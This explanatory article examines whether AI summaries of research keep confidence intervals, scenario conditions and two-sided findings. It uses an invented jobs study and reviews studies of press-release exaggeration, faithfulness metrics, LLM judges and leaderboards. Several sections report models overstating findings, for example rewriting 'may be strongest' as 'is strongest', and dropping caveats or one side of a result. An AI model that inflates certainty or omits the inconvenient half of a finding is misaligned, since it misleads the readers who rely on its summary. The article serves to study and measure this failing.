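# Do AI summaries keep uncertainty ranges and two-sided findings?

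## What a summary has to keep from an uncertain or two-sided finding

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people often ask them to summarize research. For example, a doctor might paste in a clinical trial report, or a student a set of abstracts. Research findings are hard to summarize because researchers often report a range instead of a single number, an estimate that holds only under some assumption, or effects in opposite directions. A summary can keep all of this or give the reader only one alarming or reassuring figure.

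### An invented study of jobs

Suppose that, in an invented study, economists estimate how a new technology will affect employment over ten years. If firms adopt it quickly, the economists expect job losses equal to 5.5% of present jobs (95% interval 2% to 9%) and job gains equal to 3.5% (95% interval 1% to 6%). If firms adopt it slowly, the economists cannot detect an effect.

An *interval* is a lower and an upper bound around an estimate. A *scenario condition* is an assumption under which an estimate holds, such as "if firms adopt the technology fast". A *two-sided finding* is a result with estimates that point in opposite directions, such as losses and gains, or a set of studies that disagree. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "suggests" or "in this sample".

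A sentence can express doubt without a hedge. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings sounded, and the number of hedges correlated only moderately with their ratings (r = 0.55). One of their examples, which calls for further research into whether a relationship is causal, is plainly doubtful but contains no word from the usual lists of hedges.

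According to the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% attached to an interval such as 2% to 9% describes the method used to compute it. The true loss is either inside that interval or outside it, so the 95% is not the chance that the true loss lies between 2% and 9%. If economists ran very many such studies and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided that every assumption behind the calculation was correct. The interval therefore does not account for the possibility that the economists modelled the labour market badly. The loss could also be greater than 9%, since a true loss of 10% would fit the data only a little less well.

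Trained people also misread confidence intervals. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and statisticians, and found that they often mistook the intervals for probability ranges. Readers may therefore misunderstand an interval even when a summary keeps it. To explain it plainly, a summary could adapt a model sentence from *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* and say that losses from 2% to 9% are the ones most compatible with the data, given the statistical model.

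Most readers will want the net effect. The central estimates give 3.5 − 5.5 = −2.0%. The uncertainty takes more work. The interval for losses extends 3.5 points either side of its centre and the interval for gains 2.5 points. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, these half-widths combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

√(3.5² + 2.5²) = √18.5 ≈ 4.3

The net effect is then −2.0%, with an interval from about −6.3 to +2.3. Zero lies inside it, which does not show that employment will stay the same. Zero is one value compatible with the data, as *There are no alternative hypotheses in tests of null hypotheses* explains, and so are a loss of 5% and a gain of 2%. (For the same reason, "no detectable effect" under slow adoption is a weaker statement than "no effect".)

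The width of the interval depends heavily on whether the two errors are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the half-width is √(18.5 − 17.5ρ). When ρ is above about 0.83, the half-width is less than 2.0 and the interval excludes zero. When ρ is −1, the interval runs from −8 to +4. The two published intervals alone don't show which case applies, so a bare "net loss of 2%" is more precise than anything the economists reported.

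### Four ways to collapse it

*Collapse* means replacing an interval, a conditional estimate or a two-sided finding with one figure or one direction. The crudest version gives only the worst bound, as in "New technology could destroy 9% of jobs." The word "could" makes this technically defensible, and the sentence would pass a check that only looked for hedges. A version that looks better gives only the central figures, as in "With fast adoption, the technology will destroy 5.5% of jobs and create 3.5%." This keeps the condition and both sides, but the reader will subtract, get a net loss of 2%, and never learn that the data are also compatible with a net gain.

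A writer can also keep every number and drop the condition: "The technology will destroy 2% to 9% of jobs and create 1% to 6%." This leaves out the slow scenario, in which the economists could detect nothing. Or the writer can drop one side: "If adoption is fast, expect job losses of 5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)." Everything in this last sentence matches the source. Its fault is *omission*, the loss of source content from a summary whose remaining statements may all be correct. A summary that dropped the job losses instead would report only the good news about new jobs, so collapse can reassure readers as easily as it can alarm them.

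Lack of space is no reason to leave any of this out. This summary includes all of it in 28 words: "If adoption is fast, estimated job losses are 5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9) and gains 3.5% (1 to 6); if adoption is slow, no effect is detectable."

### Faithfulness, truth and confidence

*Faithfulness* is agreement between a summary and its source, whether or not the source is true. Suppose the economists made a programming error and the real loss under fast adoption will be 1%. A summary that gives their 5.5% would still be faithful, and one that corrected it to 1% would not. Researchers who test summaries mostly measure faithfulness, because they can check it against a document without settling the economics. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that three of the ten models they tested produced broader conclusions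 than the source in 26% to 73% of cases. They used the original text as their standard and did not judge whether its conclusions were warranted, so under this approach a summary that repeats an overstated abstract counts as faithful.

A summary can be unfaithful even if it contains no invented facts. In the journalism tasks in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), the models' errors were mainly interpretations and characterizations that the documents did not support. "Economists warn of a jobs crisis" would be such an error in a summary of the invented study.

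A model's confidence in its own answers is different from the uncertainty in the finding it summarizes. A model is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it assigns 70% probability, about 70% are right. But a summary of the job study should convey the economists' uncertainty. The model may be almost certain that the paper gives a range of 2 to 9, and it should still report that wide range. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish *expressed certainty*, meaning how sure a text sounds about a claim, from both factual accuracy and calibration. They found that expressed certainty shifted in up to 75% of model rewrites, which better calibration would not obviously fix.

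In *pretraining*, developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which typically includes research papers as well as abstracts, press releases and news stories about them. Developers then collect judgements of which of two answers to the same request is better, and train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Neither stage includes a check by default that an uncertainty range in the source appears in the summary, and a rater who prefers a short, clear, confident answer may not have read the paper.

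### How often people overstate findings

How well people preserve uncertainty and two-sided findings in their own summaries matters because models learn from human writing, and because the realistic alternative to a model's summary is often a press release or news story, which may be no better.

The best-known measurements of exaggeration in health press releases come from a group at Cardiff University. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The study counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the paper, made a stronger causal claim from correlational data, or went further than the paper in applying non-human research to people.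 *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis on 534 releases from journals, and *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated it on newer university releases.

| Texts compared with the paper | Advice | Causal claims | Non-human results applied to people |
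|---|---|---|---|
| University releases, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues, 2014) | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News about them | 36% | 39% | 47% |
| Journal releases, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues, 2016) | 23% | 21% | too few to analyse fully |
| News about them | 27% | 38% | too few to analyse fully |
| University releases, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues, 2019) | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| News about them | 55% | 49% | 33% |

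Much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. In the 2011 university sample, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as exaggeration. Readers do not consistently see "might cause" as stronger than "linked to" or "associated with", so Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, stopped counting a change from one such phrase to another as exaggeration. On a similar definition, the 2011 rate for causal claims in university releases drops from 33% to 19%. Under the stricter rule, the rate fell from 28% in early 2014 to 13% a year later. However, about 40% of the 168 correlational papers in that sample already made causal claims, and comparing a release with its paper cannot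 detect those.

In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) compared press releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people exposed to repeated head impacts, with the papers' abstracts. They found stronger causal language in 39 of 61 releases (63.9%). This newer figure looks worse but deserves less weight, because their score averages points for listed words regardless of context, and a release counts as stronger if it scores even slightly above its abstract. The largest gap in the sample comes from a release with only one listed word. They classed five releases as severe spin and eight as more cautious than the abstract.

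Researchers disagree about whether journalists make findings sound more or less certain. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had annotators label findings from papers alongside the same findings in news and tweets. News reports sounded more certain than the paper in 33% of pairs. They were more general in 42.5% and less general in 28.5%. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between annotators was low. Pei and Jurgens, using 6,586 matched findings and a trained classifier, found that news was on average less certain than the abstract, perhaps partly because journalists replace exact numbers with words like "roughly". Both results can be right, since a third of findings can gain certainty while the average falls.

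There is less evidence on intervals and two-sided findings. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* (Heston, 2024) checked 50 news reports of randomized trials. The report's conclusion matched the trial's in 86% of cases, but only 38% of reports gave a p-value or a confidence interval and only 28% mentioned limitations. All seven mismatches were overstatements, and several lost information in the ways described above. One report left out the trial arm with negative results, another dropped an age restriction, and a third dropped "might" from its title. *Quality of information in news media reports* (Oxman, Larun and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier studies and estimated that 40% of health news reports adequately address harms, though the interval runs from 23% to 61%.

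Media coverage can lean towards either the benefits or the risks. Of the 35 articles on breast-screening guidelines examined in *Media Reporting of the 2024 US Preventive Services Task Force Mammography Guideline*, 94.3% described benefits and 20% mentioned overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. British reporting on home medical tests focused on the risks instead, according to *The Online Market for Healthcare Self‐Testing Kits*.

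There is little evidence that caution makes a story less likely to be covered, though writers sometimes use that argument to defend overstatement. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 312 press releases, some of which received suggested edits to match causal claims to the strength of the evidence. In both groups, 55% of releases received news coverage. The trial showed no sign that caution reduced coverage, although the comparison was blunt because many unedited releases were already cautious.

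### When simplification is legitimate

Some departures from the source are harmless or even useful. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are essential to science when the evidence warrants them, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for them now. Bratton and colleagues acknowledge that their coding rules counted some good practice as exaggerated advice, such as a press officer adding a warning against overindulgence when reporting a study on the benefits of chocolate. A summary for a patient may also need different wording from one for a cardiologist.

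A reasonable test is whether the simpler version would lead its reader to a different conclusion. "Fast adoption could cost 2 to 9 jobs in every hundred and create 1 to 6; with slow adoption, the economists could not detect an effect" omits the central estimates and the confidence level. But a worried reader would still learn that the outcome depends on the speed of adoption and that jobs may be created as well as lost, which none of the four collapsed versions conveys in full. The omissions matter more to a researcher who needs the central estimates for a calculation. And when someone has asked only for a summary, Peters and Chin-Yee regard any broadening of the conclusions as a fault, however readable the result.

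## What summarization benchmarks measure and what they miss

A summarization *benchmark* is a set of documents and summaries with a rule for scoring the summaries. Researchers use benchmarks to compare how well models summarize, and to compare *metrics*, the automatic methods that score summaries so that people don't have to read them all. Most of these benchmarks score faithfulness, and a summary can omit findings and still be faithful, so a high score may be weak evidence that a summary avoids collapse.

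### How faithfulness metrics work

Many metrics test for *entailment*, the relation in which one text must be true if another is. Developers train a model on pairs of texts labeled by whether one entails the other. To score a summary, they give the model each sentence with some or all of the source, and the model estimates the probability that the source entails the sentence. Some developers make training examples by adding mistakes to correct sentences. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) describes one such metric, FactCC, whose developers trained it on news summaries with four types of artificial mistake. FactCC may do worse on types of mistake that were not in its training examples.

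In question-answering metrics, one model writes questions about the summary. Another model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the metric compares the answers. For "New technology could destroy 9% of jobs", a question might be "What share of jobs could new technology destroy?" The answer from the summary is 9%. The answer from the source could be 5.5%, "2% to 9%" or "no detectable effect", depending on which passage the model picks. No question will be about job gains, because the questions come from the summary, which doesn't mention them.

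Since one sentence can contain several statements, other metrics split the summary into small claims first. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had a language model break each summary sentence into *atomic facts* and then filtered out the unnecessary ones. An entailment model compared each remaining fact with the source sentences one at a time, and the fact kept its highest score. A sentence with N facts then gets their average:

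sentence faithfulness = (1/N) × sum over its facts of [highest entailment score against any one source sentence]

Scoring a summary sentence by its best match with a single source sentence can miss the conditions of a scenario. Suppose economists write, "We first assume that firms adopt the technology quickly. Estimated job losses are 5.5%." The summary "Estimated job losses are 5.5%" gets a near-perfect score because it matches the second sentence, and the score doesn't reflect the missing assumption from the first.

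An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores another model's output. In the simplest version, a researcher gives the judge the document and one summary sentence and asks for a yes or no. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, told their judges to accept a sentence if the document stated or implied it. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had their judges give a reason and copy out the first unsupported phrase they found, and counted a summary as faulty if the judge copied out anything. In FineSurE, a framework that Yang and colleagues also used, the judge compares each sentence with the source and names the type of error.

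Different metrics can give very different impressions of the same model. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, write long summaries of Wikipedia text of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The summaries scored 86.8% for faithfulness on FineSurE, with GPT-4 as the judge. On the atomic-fact metric, they averaged 0.76 in the first fifth of the summaries and 0.61 in the last. The two scales are not directly comparable, but someone who saw only one of these results could easily be too reassured or too worried.

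The decline towards the end occurred in most of the models tested, though not in Mistral 7B, and it also occurred when Llama summarized biomedical papers. This could be bad for caveats, because research papers often discuss their limitations late, and a long summary that follows the paper's order will reach them where the model is least reliable.

### Two formulas and the four collapsed summaries

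All these methods start from the summary and look for support in the source. With claims as the unit, the score is:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims in the summary

To find out what a summary left out, someone has to start from the source instead:

completeness = key source facts that the summary covers ÷ all key source facts

In TofuEval, Tang and colleagues measured completeness by having an annotator list the points an ideal summary would include and then check each summary for them. They had found that rating completeness on a five-point scale gave worse results, because annotators' views of what was important shifted with the summaries they had just read.

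By a reasonable count, the invented job study has six key facts: the central estimate for losses, the interval for losses, the central estimate for gains, the interval for gains, the condition that adoption is fast, and the result under slow adoption. Whether a summary counts as faithful depends on how strict the checker is. A lenient checker accepts a claim if its direction and numbers match the source, while a strict one also rejects claims that present an estimate as certain or omit a necessary condition.

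| Summary | Faithfulness (lenient) | Faithfulness (strict) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New technology could destroy 9% of jobs." | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/6 |
| "With fast adoption, the technology will destroy 5.5% of jobs and create 3.5%." | 2/2 | 0/2 | 3/6 |
| "The technology will destroy 2% to 9% of jobs and create 1% to 6%." | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/6 |
| "If adoption is fast, expect job losses of 5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)." | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3/6 |
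| The full 28-word summary | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 |

Both checkers give the crudest summary full marks for faithfulness. They also give full marks to "losses could reach 9%", which is again defensible because of the word "could". But that sentence covers none of the six key facts, because it gives only one end of an interval. A stricter checker does worse, because it fails two summaries that are more informative and still passes this one.

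A completeness score can detect missing intervals, but only if the list of key facts includes them. If the annotator had listed only the central loss, the central gain and the result under slow adoption, the summary with only central figures would score 2/3, with no penalty for omitting the intervals. In TofuEval, a single annotator wrote each list because reconciling several was impractical.

Completeness also treats every omission alike. The summary without intervals and the summary without job gains both score 3/6, although they mislead readers in different ways.

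### Where error taxonomies put a lost hedge

Researchers often sort unfaithful sentences by type of error, which shows whether a benchmark can detect a lost hedge. A summary that changes "may" to "will" contains an error of *modality*, the linguistic term for the expression of possibility or necessity.

Pagnoni and colleagues collected judgements on 2,250 news summaries from nine systems for their FRANK benchmark. One of its seven error types, *circumstance error*, covers mistakes about location, time, manner, direction and modality, so a wrong date and a lost "may" count as the same type of error. Circumstance errors make up 13% in the breakdown of faulty summaries. Modality errors therefore make up at most 13%, but the published categories don't give their exact share.

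*CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021; a different Tang from the one who led TofuEval) gave modality errors their own category, such as when a summary turns "School may be cancelled today" into "School is cancelled today". Annotators checked summaries by three language models of the time, BART, Pegasus and T5. They found modality errors in 3% to 6% of summaries of 100 online chats and 5% to 20% of summaries of 20 business meetings, though the meeting figures represent only one to four summaries per model.

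Omission was far more common. The annotators marked 55% to 63% of the chat summaries and 80% to 90% of the meeting summaries as missing information. They did not record what was missing, which in some summaries may have been a condition or the other side of an argument.

The low rate of modality errors in CONFIT is weak evidence that models keep hedges, because it is a share of all summaries, including summaries of chats in which nobody hedged. If only one chat in ten contained an important "may", an error rate of 5% would mean that the models lost it in half of those chats. The rewriting experiments by Belem and colleagues avoid this problem because they measure expressed certainty directly.

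CONFIT is also the name of a training method for reducing factual errors. With this method, modality errors in chat summaries fell from 6% to 1% for BART but rose from 3% to 5% for Pegasus and from 5% to 8% for T5. Each model was tested on 100 summaries, so these are changes of two to five summaries, and they don't show that the method helps with hedges.

TofuEval has the most detailed treatment. Professional linguists annotated 1,479 summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, and three of the seven error types concern how a claim is put:

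- *Tense/modality error*: the summary uses the wrong tense or modal verb. In one case a judge's ruling could allow students to graduate, and the summary said that it had.
- *Stating opinion as fact*: the summary presents someone's view as established.
- *Nuanced meaning shift*: the summary subtly twists the source, for example by saying that a trial will "begin" when it will resume.

Counting hedges is not enough, as one example shows. In an interview about poor service, a travel expert said he thought that airlines had forfeited their right to operate without government intervention, and that intervention was inevitable. A model wrote, "Government intervention may be needed as airlines have forfeited the right to self-regulate." The annotators marked this as opinion stated as fact because the summary presents the forfeiture as settled. In their note, they didn't mention that the summary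 also makes the expert sound less certain about intervention than he was. Adding a hedge also changes the certainty expressed, and it can reassure readers about something the source treats as nearly certain.

The best summarizer in TofuEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo, made errors in 8.8% of its sentences about the main topics of interviews and 4.4% of those about the main topics of council meetings. The averages across all five models were 17.5% and 14.4%. Errors in hedging are only part of these totals.

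These rates are out of date because the models are several generations old. The choice of documents is a more lasting limitation. Tang and colleagues compare seven benchmarks in TofuEval, including their own. Four consist of news, two of dialogue and one of a mixture, and their average document lengths range from 130 to 950 words. Chats and council meetings rarely contain confidence intervals, so a model could do very well on these tests and still mishandle confidence intervals.

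### How well metrics caught the errors

Pagnoni and colleagues measured how closely each metric correlated with human judgement, after adjusting for differences between systems and datasets. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship. Two entailment metrics, FactCC and DAE, had correlations of 0.20 and 0.16. The question-answering metrics, QAGS and FEQA, scored 0.06 and 0.00. ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one, scored 0.14.

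Question-answering metrics seem especially poorly suited to checking whether a summary keeps hedges. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that these metrics miss errors in how sentences connect because their training questions are mostly about entities such as people and places. If so, few questions will test whether an event happened or only might have. This remains a guess because FRANK has no separate result for modality.

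In TofuEval, Tang and colleagues reported how often metrics passed faulty sentences and flagged correct ones. For sentences about the main topics of interviews, GPT-4 as a judge passed 68.8% of the faulty sentences and flagged 1.4% of the correct ones. AlignScore, an entailment metric, passed 37.9% and flagged 23.9%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty sentences caught and the share of correct sentences passed, was 64.9% for GPT-4 and 69.2% for AlignScore. A metric that gives every sentence the same verdict scores 50%.

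The older metrics caught more errors of every type than the LLM judges did, including the three types that concern how a claim is worded. This is partly because they flagged more sentences. Every metric was best at catching information that was absent from the source, perhaps because unfamiliar names and events are easy to spot. Dropping a "may" changes none of the names, events or numbers, so a metric has much less evidence of the error.

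More recent judges are much better. Atasoy and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older collections of news summaries. On SummEval, the judges matched the original human labels for 88.7% and 86.9% of summaries, but a judge that passed every summary would have scored 81.6%. On QAGS-C, where about half the summaries are faulty, they scored 86.0% and 87.7%, which is much stronger evidence of skill. But these labels record only whether a summary contains an unsupported statement, so a judge could match all of them and still never detect that a summary had dropped an uncertainty range or one side of a two-sided finding.

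### How far to trust the human labels

Benchmark designers usually treat human labels as the correct answers. They also usually count a summary as unfaithful if even one sentence is unsupported. But most benchmarks record only one human label per summary, and it's unclear whether annotators apply this rule.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this with five openly available models as judges. Each model judged every sentence separately, and the researchers combined its verdicts in two ways. The minimum follows the official rule and gives a summary 0 if any sentence fails. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with three good sentences out of four scores 0.75. The researchers then checked which method better matched people's verdicts on whole summaries.

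On two of the four benchmarks, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges. One was HaluEval, where the largest judge's correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. The other was part of AggreFact, which pools summaries from earlier datasets. On the remaining two, the mean did better for only three of the five judges, and the differences were mostly small. Annotators therefore seem to forgive an error in an otherwise accurate summary, at least on some benchmarks.

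Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern. If a judge wrongly fails one sentence, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean barely moves, which would favour the mean even if the annotators had followed the rule perfectly. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high a judge's error rate would have to be to explain the result. They then had an annotator check 492 sentences, and every judge's error rate was below that level.

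They also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. An annotator reviewed up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark and agreed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Some of those 61 overstated the source. Summaries flagged this way made up 40% of those labelled faithful in one part of AggreFact and 2% in another.

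A study summary that drops a condition could easily benefit from this leniency, since the sentences around the omission are often accurate. The leniency can also affect how metrics are ranked and models are trained. Researchers rank metrics by their agreement with human labels, so a metric that overlooks isolated errors may rank above a stricter one, and developers sometimes use such metrics as rewards in training.

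Atasoy and colleagues found further signs of error in the original labels. Two people reviewed 41 summaries from QAGS-C and 100 from SummEval on which the label and the two judges did not all agree. Where both judges disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the judges in 71% of the QAGS-C cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. Many of the original labels look wrong, even though these figures probably overstate how often the judges were right. The reviewers were two of the researchers, and they saw the judges' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the judges' verdicts counted as two of the five votes.

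Annotators in TofuEval agreed only moderately about which sentences were faithful. Their kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for council meetings. One common reason was that some annotators marked sentences as inconsistent with the source when the summary was merely incomplete. The researchers removed these labels as mistakes, which was correct by their definition because they score completeness separately. But the labels suggest that some careful readers see a serious omission as a kind of unfaithfulness.

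### Leaderboards in late 2026

The best-known public ranking of models for summary faithfulness is the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting unsupported statements. Vectara began the leaderboard in 2023 and launched a harder version in late 2025, with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects that include medicine and science. Vectara instructs each model to summarize each article concisely, using only information in the article, in no more than 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5.

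At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Some much more capable models did worse, with Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all above 10%. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model today.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a second leaderboard from Vectara, and acknowledges that both trained detectors and LLM judges still struggle to identify hallucinations.

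*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes showing the judge summaries in which people have marked the errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for models that are now out of date: 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15.85% for GPT-4o and 20.74% for Qwen2.5 72B.

Neither leaderboard has a score for intervals, scenario conditions or balance. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length and the share of articles it summarized, which help identify models that avoid errors by writing very little or refusing hard articles. But a summary of normal length can still leave out the job gains. Vectara's prompt includes an instruction to maintain the tone of the passage, which might preserve some hedges, but no published figure measures whether models follow it.

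### An illustrative retention checklist

A direct test of collapse would check for the features that faithfulness scores ignore. The checklist below is an illustration, and nobody has validated it. For each feature that the source contains, a reader asks:

1. **Both bounds:** Does the summary give the lower and upper bound of each estimate it reports?
2. **Condition:** Does it state the assumption under which the estimate holds?
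3. **Opposing estimate:** If the source has results in both directions, does the summary report both?
4. **Strength of hedge:** Does it sound about as certain as the source, neither more nor less?

| Summary | Both bounds | Condition | Opposing estimate | Strength of hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New technology could destroy 9% of jobs." | No | No | No | Yes |
| "With fast adoption, the technology will destroy 5.5% of jobs and create 3.5%." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
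| "The technology will destroy 2% to 9% of jobs and create 1% to 6%." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "If adoption is fast, expect job losses of 5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)." | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The full 28-word summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reporting the four answers separately is better than adding them up. The summary that leaves out job gains would get three out of four, the highest total among the collapsed versions, although it hides half of the finding. The list also doesn't test whether a summary that says adoption must be fast explains what happens if it is slow. For a study with several scenarios, the reader should check the result for each one.

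The first three questions are fairly easy to answer by comparing the texts. The strength of a hedge is harder to measure because a list of hedging words is not enough. Researchers who study rewriting have therefore used a judge that directly compares the certainty of two texts. ConflictScore is a separate attempt to score how a text handles conflicting sources.

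## Controlled experiments on rewriting hedged sentences

Belem and colleagues tested how often models change the strength of a claim. They gave models one sentence at a time to rewrite and had a judge compare the certainty of the two versions. A change in certainty is easier to isolate this way than in a summary of a whole paper, because there is little need to add or drop content when rewriting a single sentence.

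### Measuring a change in certainty

Suppose every text has an expressed certainty c between 0 and 1. A rewrite then changes it by

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

*Certainty distortion* is the share of rewritten texts whose expressed certainty differs from that of the source. It has an upward and a downward part:

- certainty distortion = rewrites with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all rewrites
- upward distortion = rewrites with δ > 0 ÷ all rewrites
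- downward distortion = rewrites with δ < 0 ÷ all rewrites

Certainty distortion is the percentage of sentences whose certainty a model changes, regardless of how much it changes. If a model makes three out of ten sentences more certain and two less certain, its certainty distortion is 50%, with 30 percentage points from upward shifts and 20 from downward shifts.

Estimating c for each text separately didn't work well. One existing classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver was important in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore estimated δ directly. They showed an LLM judge, gpt-5.4-mini, both texts, labeled A and B, and asked which presented its main finding more confidently. The judge chose one of five answers, ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.

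LLM judges can favour a text based on its position, so the judge saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts agreed on the direction of a shift but not its size, the milder one counted. If they disagreed on the direction, the pair counted as unchanged.

The researchers first tested the judge on sentence pairs with known answers. An early version recognized 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. It also flagged a shift in 13 of 100 pairs with no intended difference, so some of the distortion in the main results is probably noise.

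Next, 129 people judged 240 pairs from the science tasks. These annotators agreed poorly with one another, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.25. The judge's verdicts correlated more strongly with the consensus than the average annotator's did (0.47 against 0.34). The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for an average reader, though individual readers will often disagree about whether a sentence became more certain. The annotators saw no radiology sentences, so the radiology results below lack this human check.

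### Results for single sentences

The experiments used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and rewrote it as a New York Times journalist would. They also paraphrased each radiology sentence and simplified it for a patient. The last two columns of the table show how many times a model raised certainty for each time it lowered it.

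| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Rises per fall, science | Rises per fall, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
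| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In science, gpt-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In radiology, gpt-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

Llama's result in radiology may depend on the judge. Belem and colleagues rescored the paraphrases with a small classifier trained on human certainty ratings, and by that measure Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of radiology paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%. Overall distortion rates were also lower with the classifier, at 25% to 36% for science paraphrases, 29% to 42% for news and 3% to 13% for radiology.

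Hedged sentences fared worse than the averages suggest. Among the quarter of scientific findings that sounded least certain, every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75%. Gemini, for example, changed a finding that the happiness response to having a child "may be strongest" the first time to "is strongest". Among the most certain quarter, the same models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50%. Sentences at either extreme have little room to become more extreme, but that alone would not make models raise certainty more often than they lower it.

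Most of the shifts were slight. Counting only the pairs that the judge called clearly different lowers the distortion rate in news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Clear rises still outnumbered clear falls in four of the five models. The headline figure of 75% is best read as the share of rewrites that differ at all on close comparison, and the share that would mislead a reader is probably much smaller.

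The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap between science and radiology. The prompt for science paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, so a model rewriting "may be" had to use a different hedge or none. The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such instruction.

### Comparison with human-written news

Belem and colleagues also ran the judge on human-written news sentences about the same findings. It flagged a shift in 23.9% of these pairs, about half the rate for the best model and a third of the rate for the worst.

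This comparison is not controlled. The human writers may have known more about the study than one sentence could convey, and they had their own editorial aims. The choice of findings may also have favoured the humans. The researchers kept only findings whose news version people had rated at least 4 on a 5-point scale for how closely it matched, which probably excluded many of the loosest human rewrites. Wührl and colleagues' figure for rises in certainty alone is 33%, higher than the 23.9% here for shifts in both directions. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions, but nobody seems to have run one.

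### Repeated rewriting, larger models and longer texts

People sometimes summarize text that a model has already rewritten, so small shifts in certainty could add up. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output for five rounds and compared every version with the original. In science, most of the distortion appeared in the first round. In radiology, the share of sentences with raised certainty grew by another 13 to 20 percentage points by the fifth round, while the share with lowered certainty stayed flat. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

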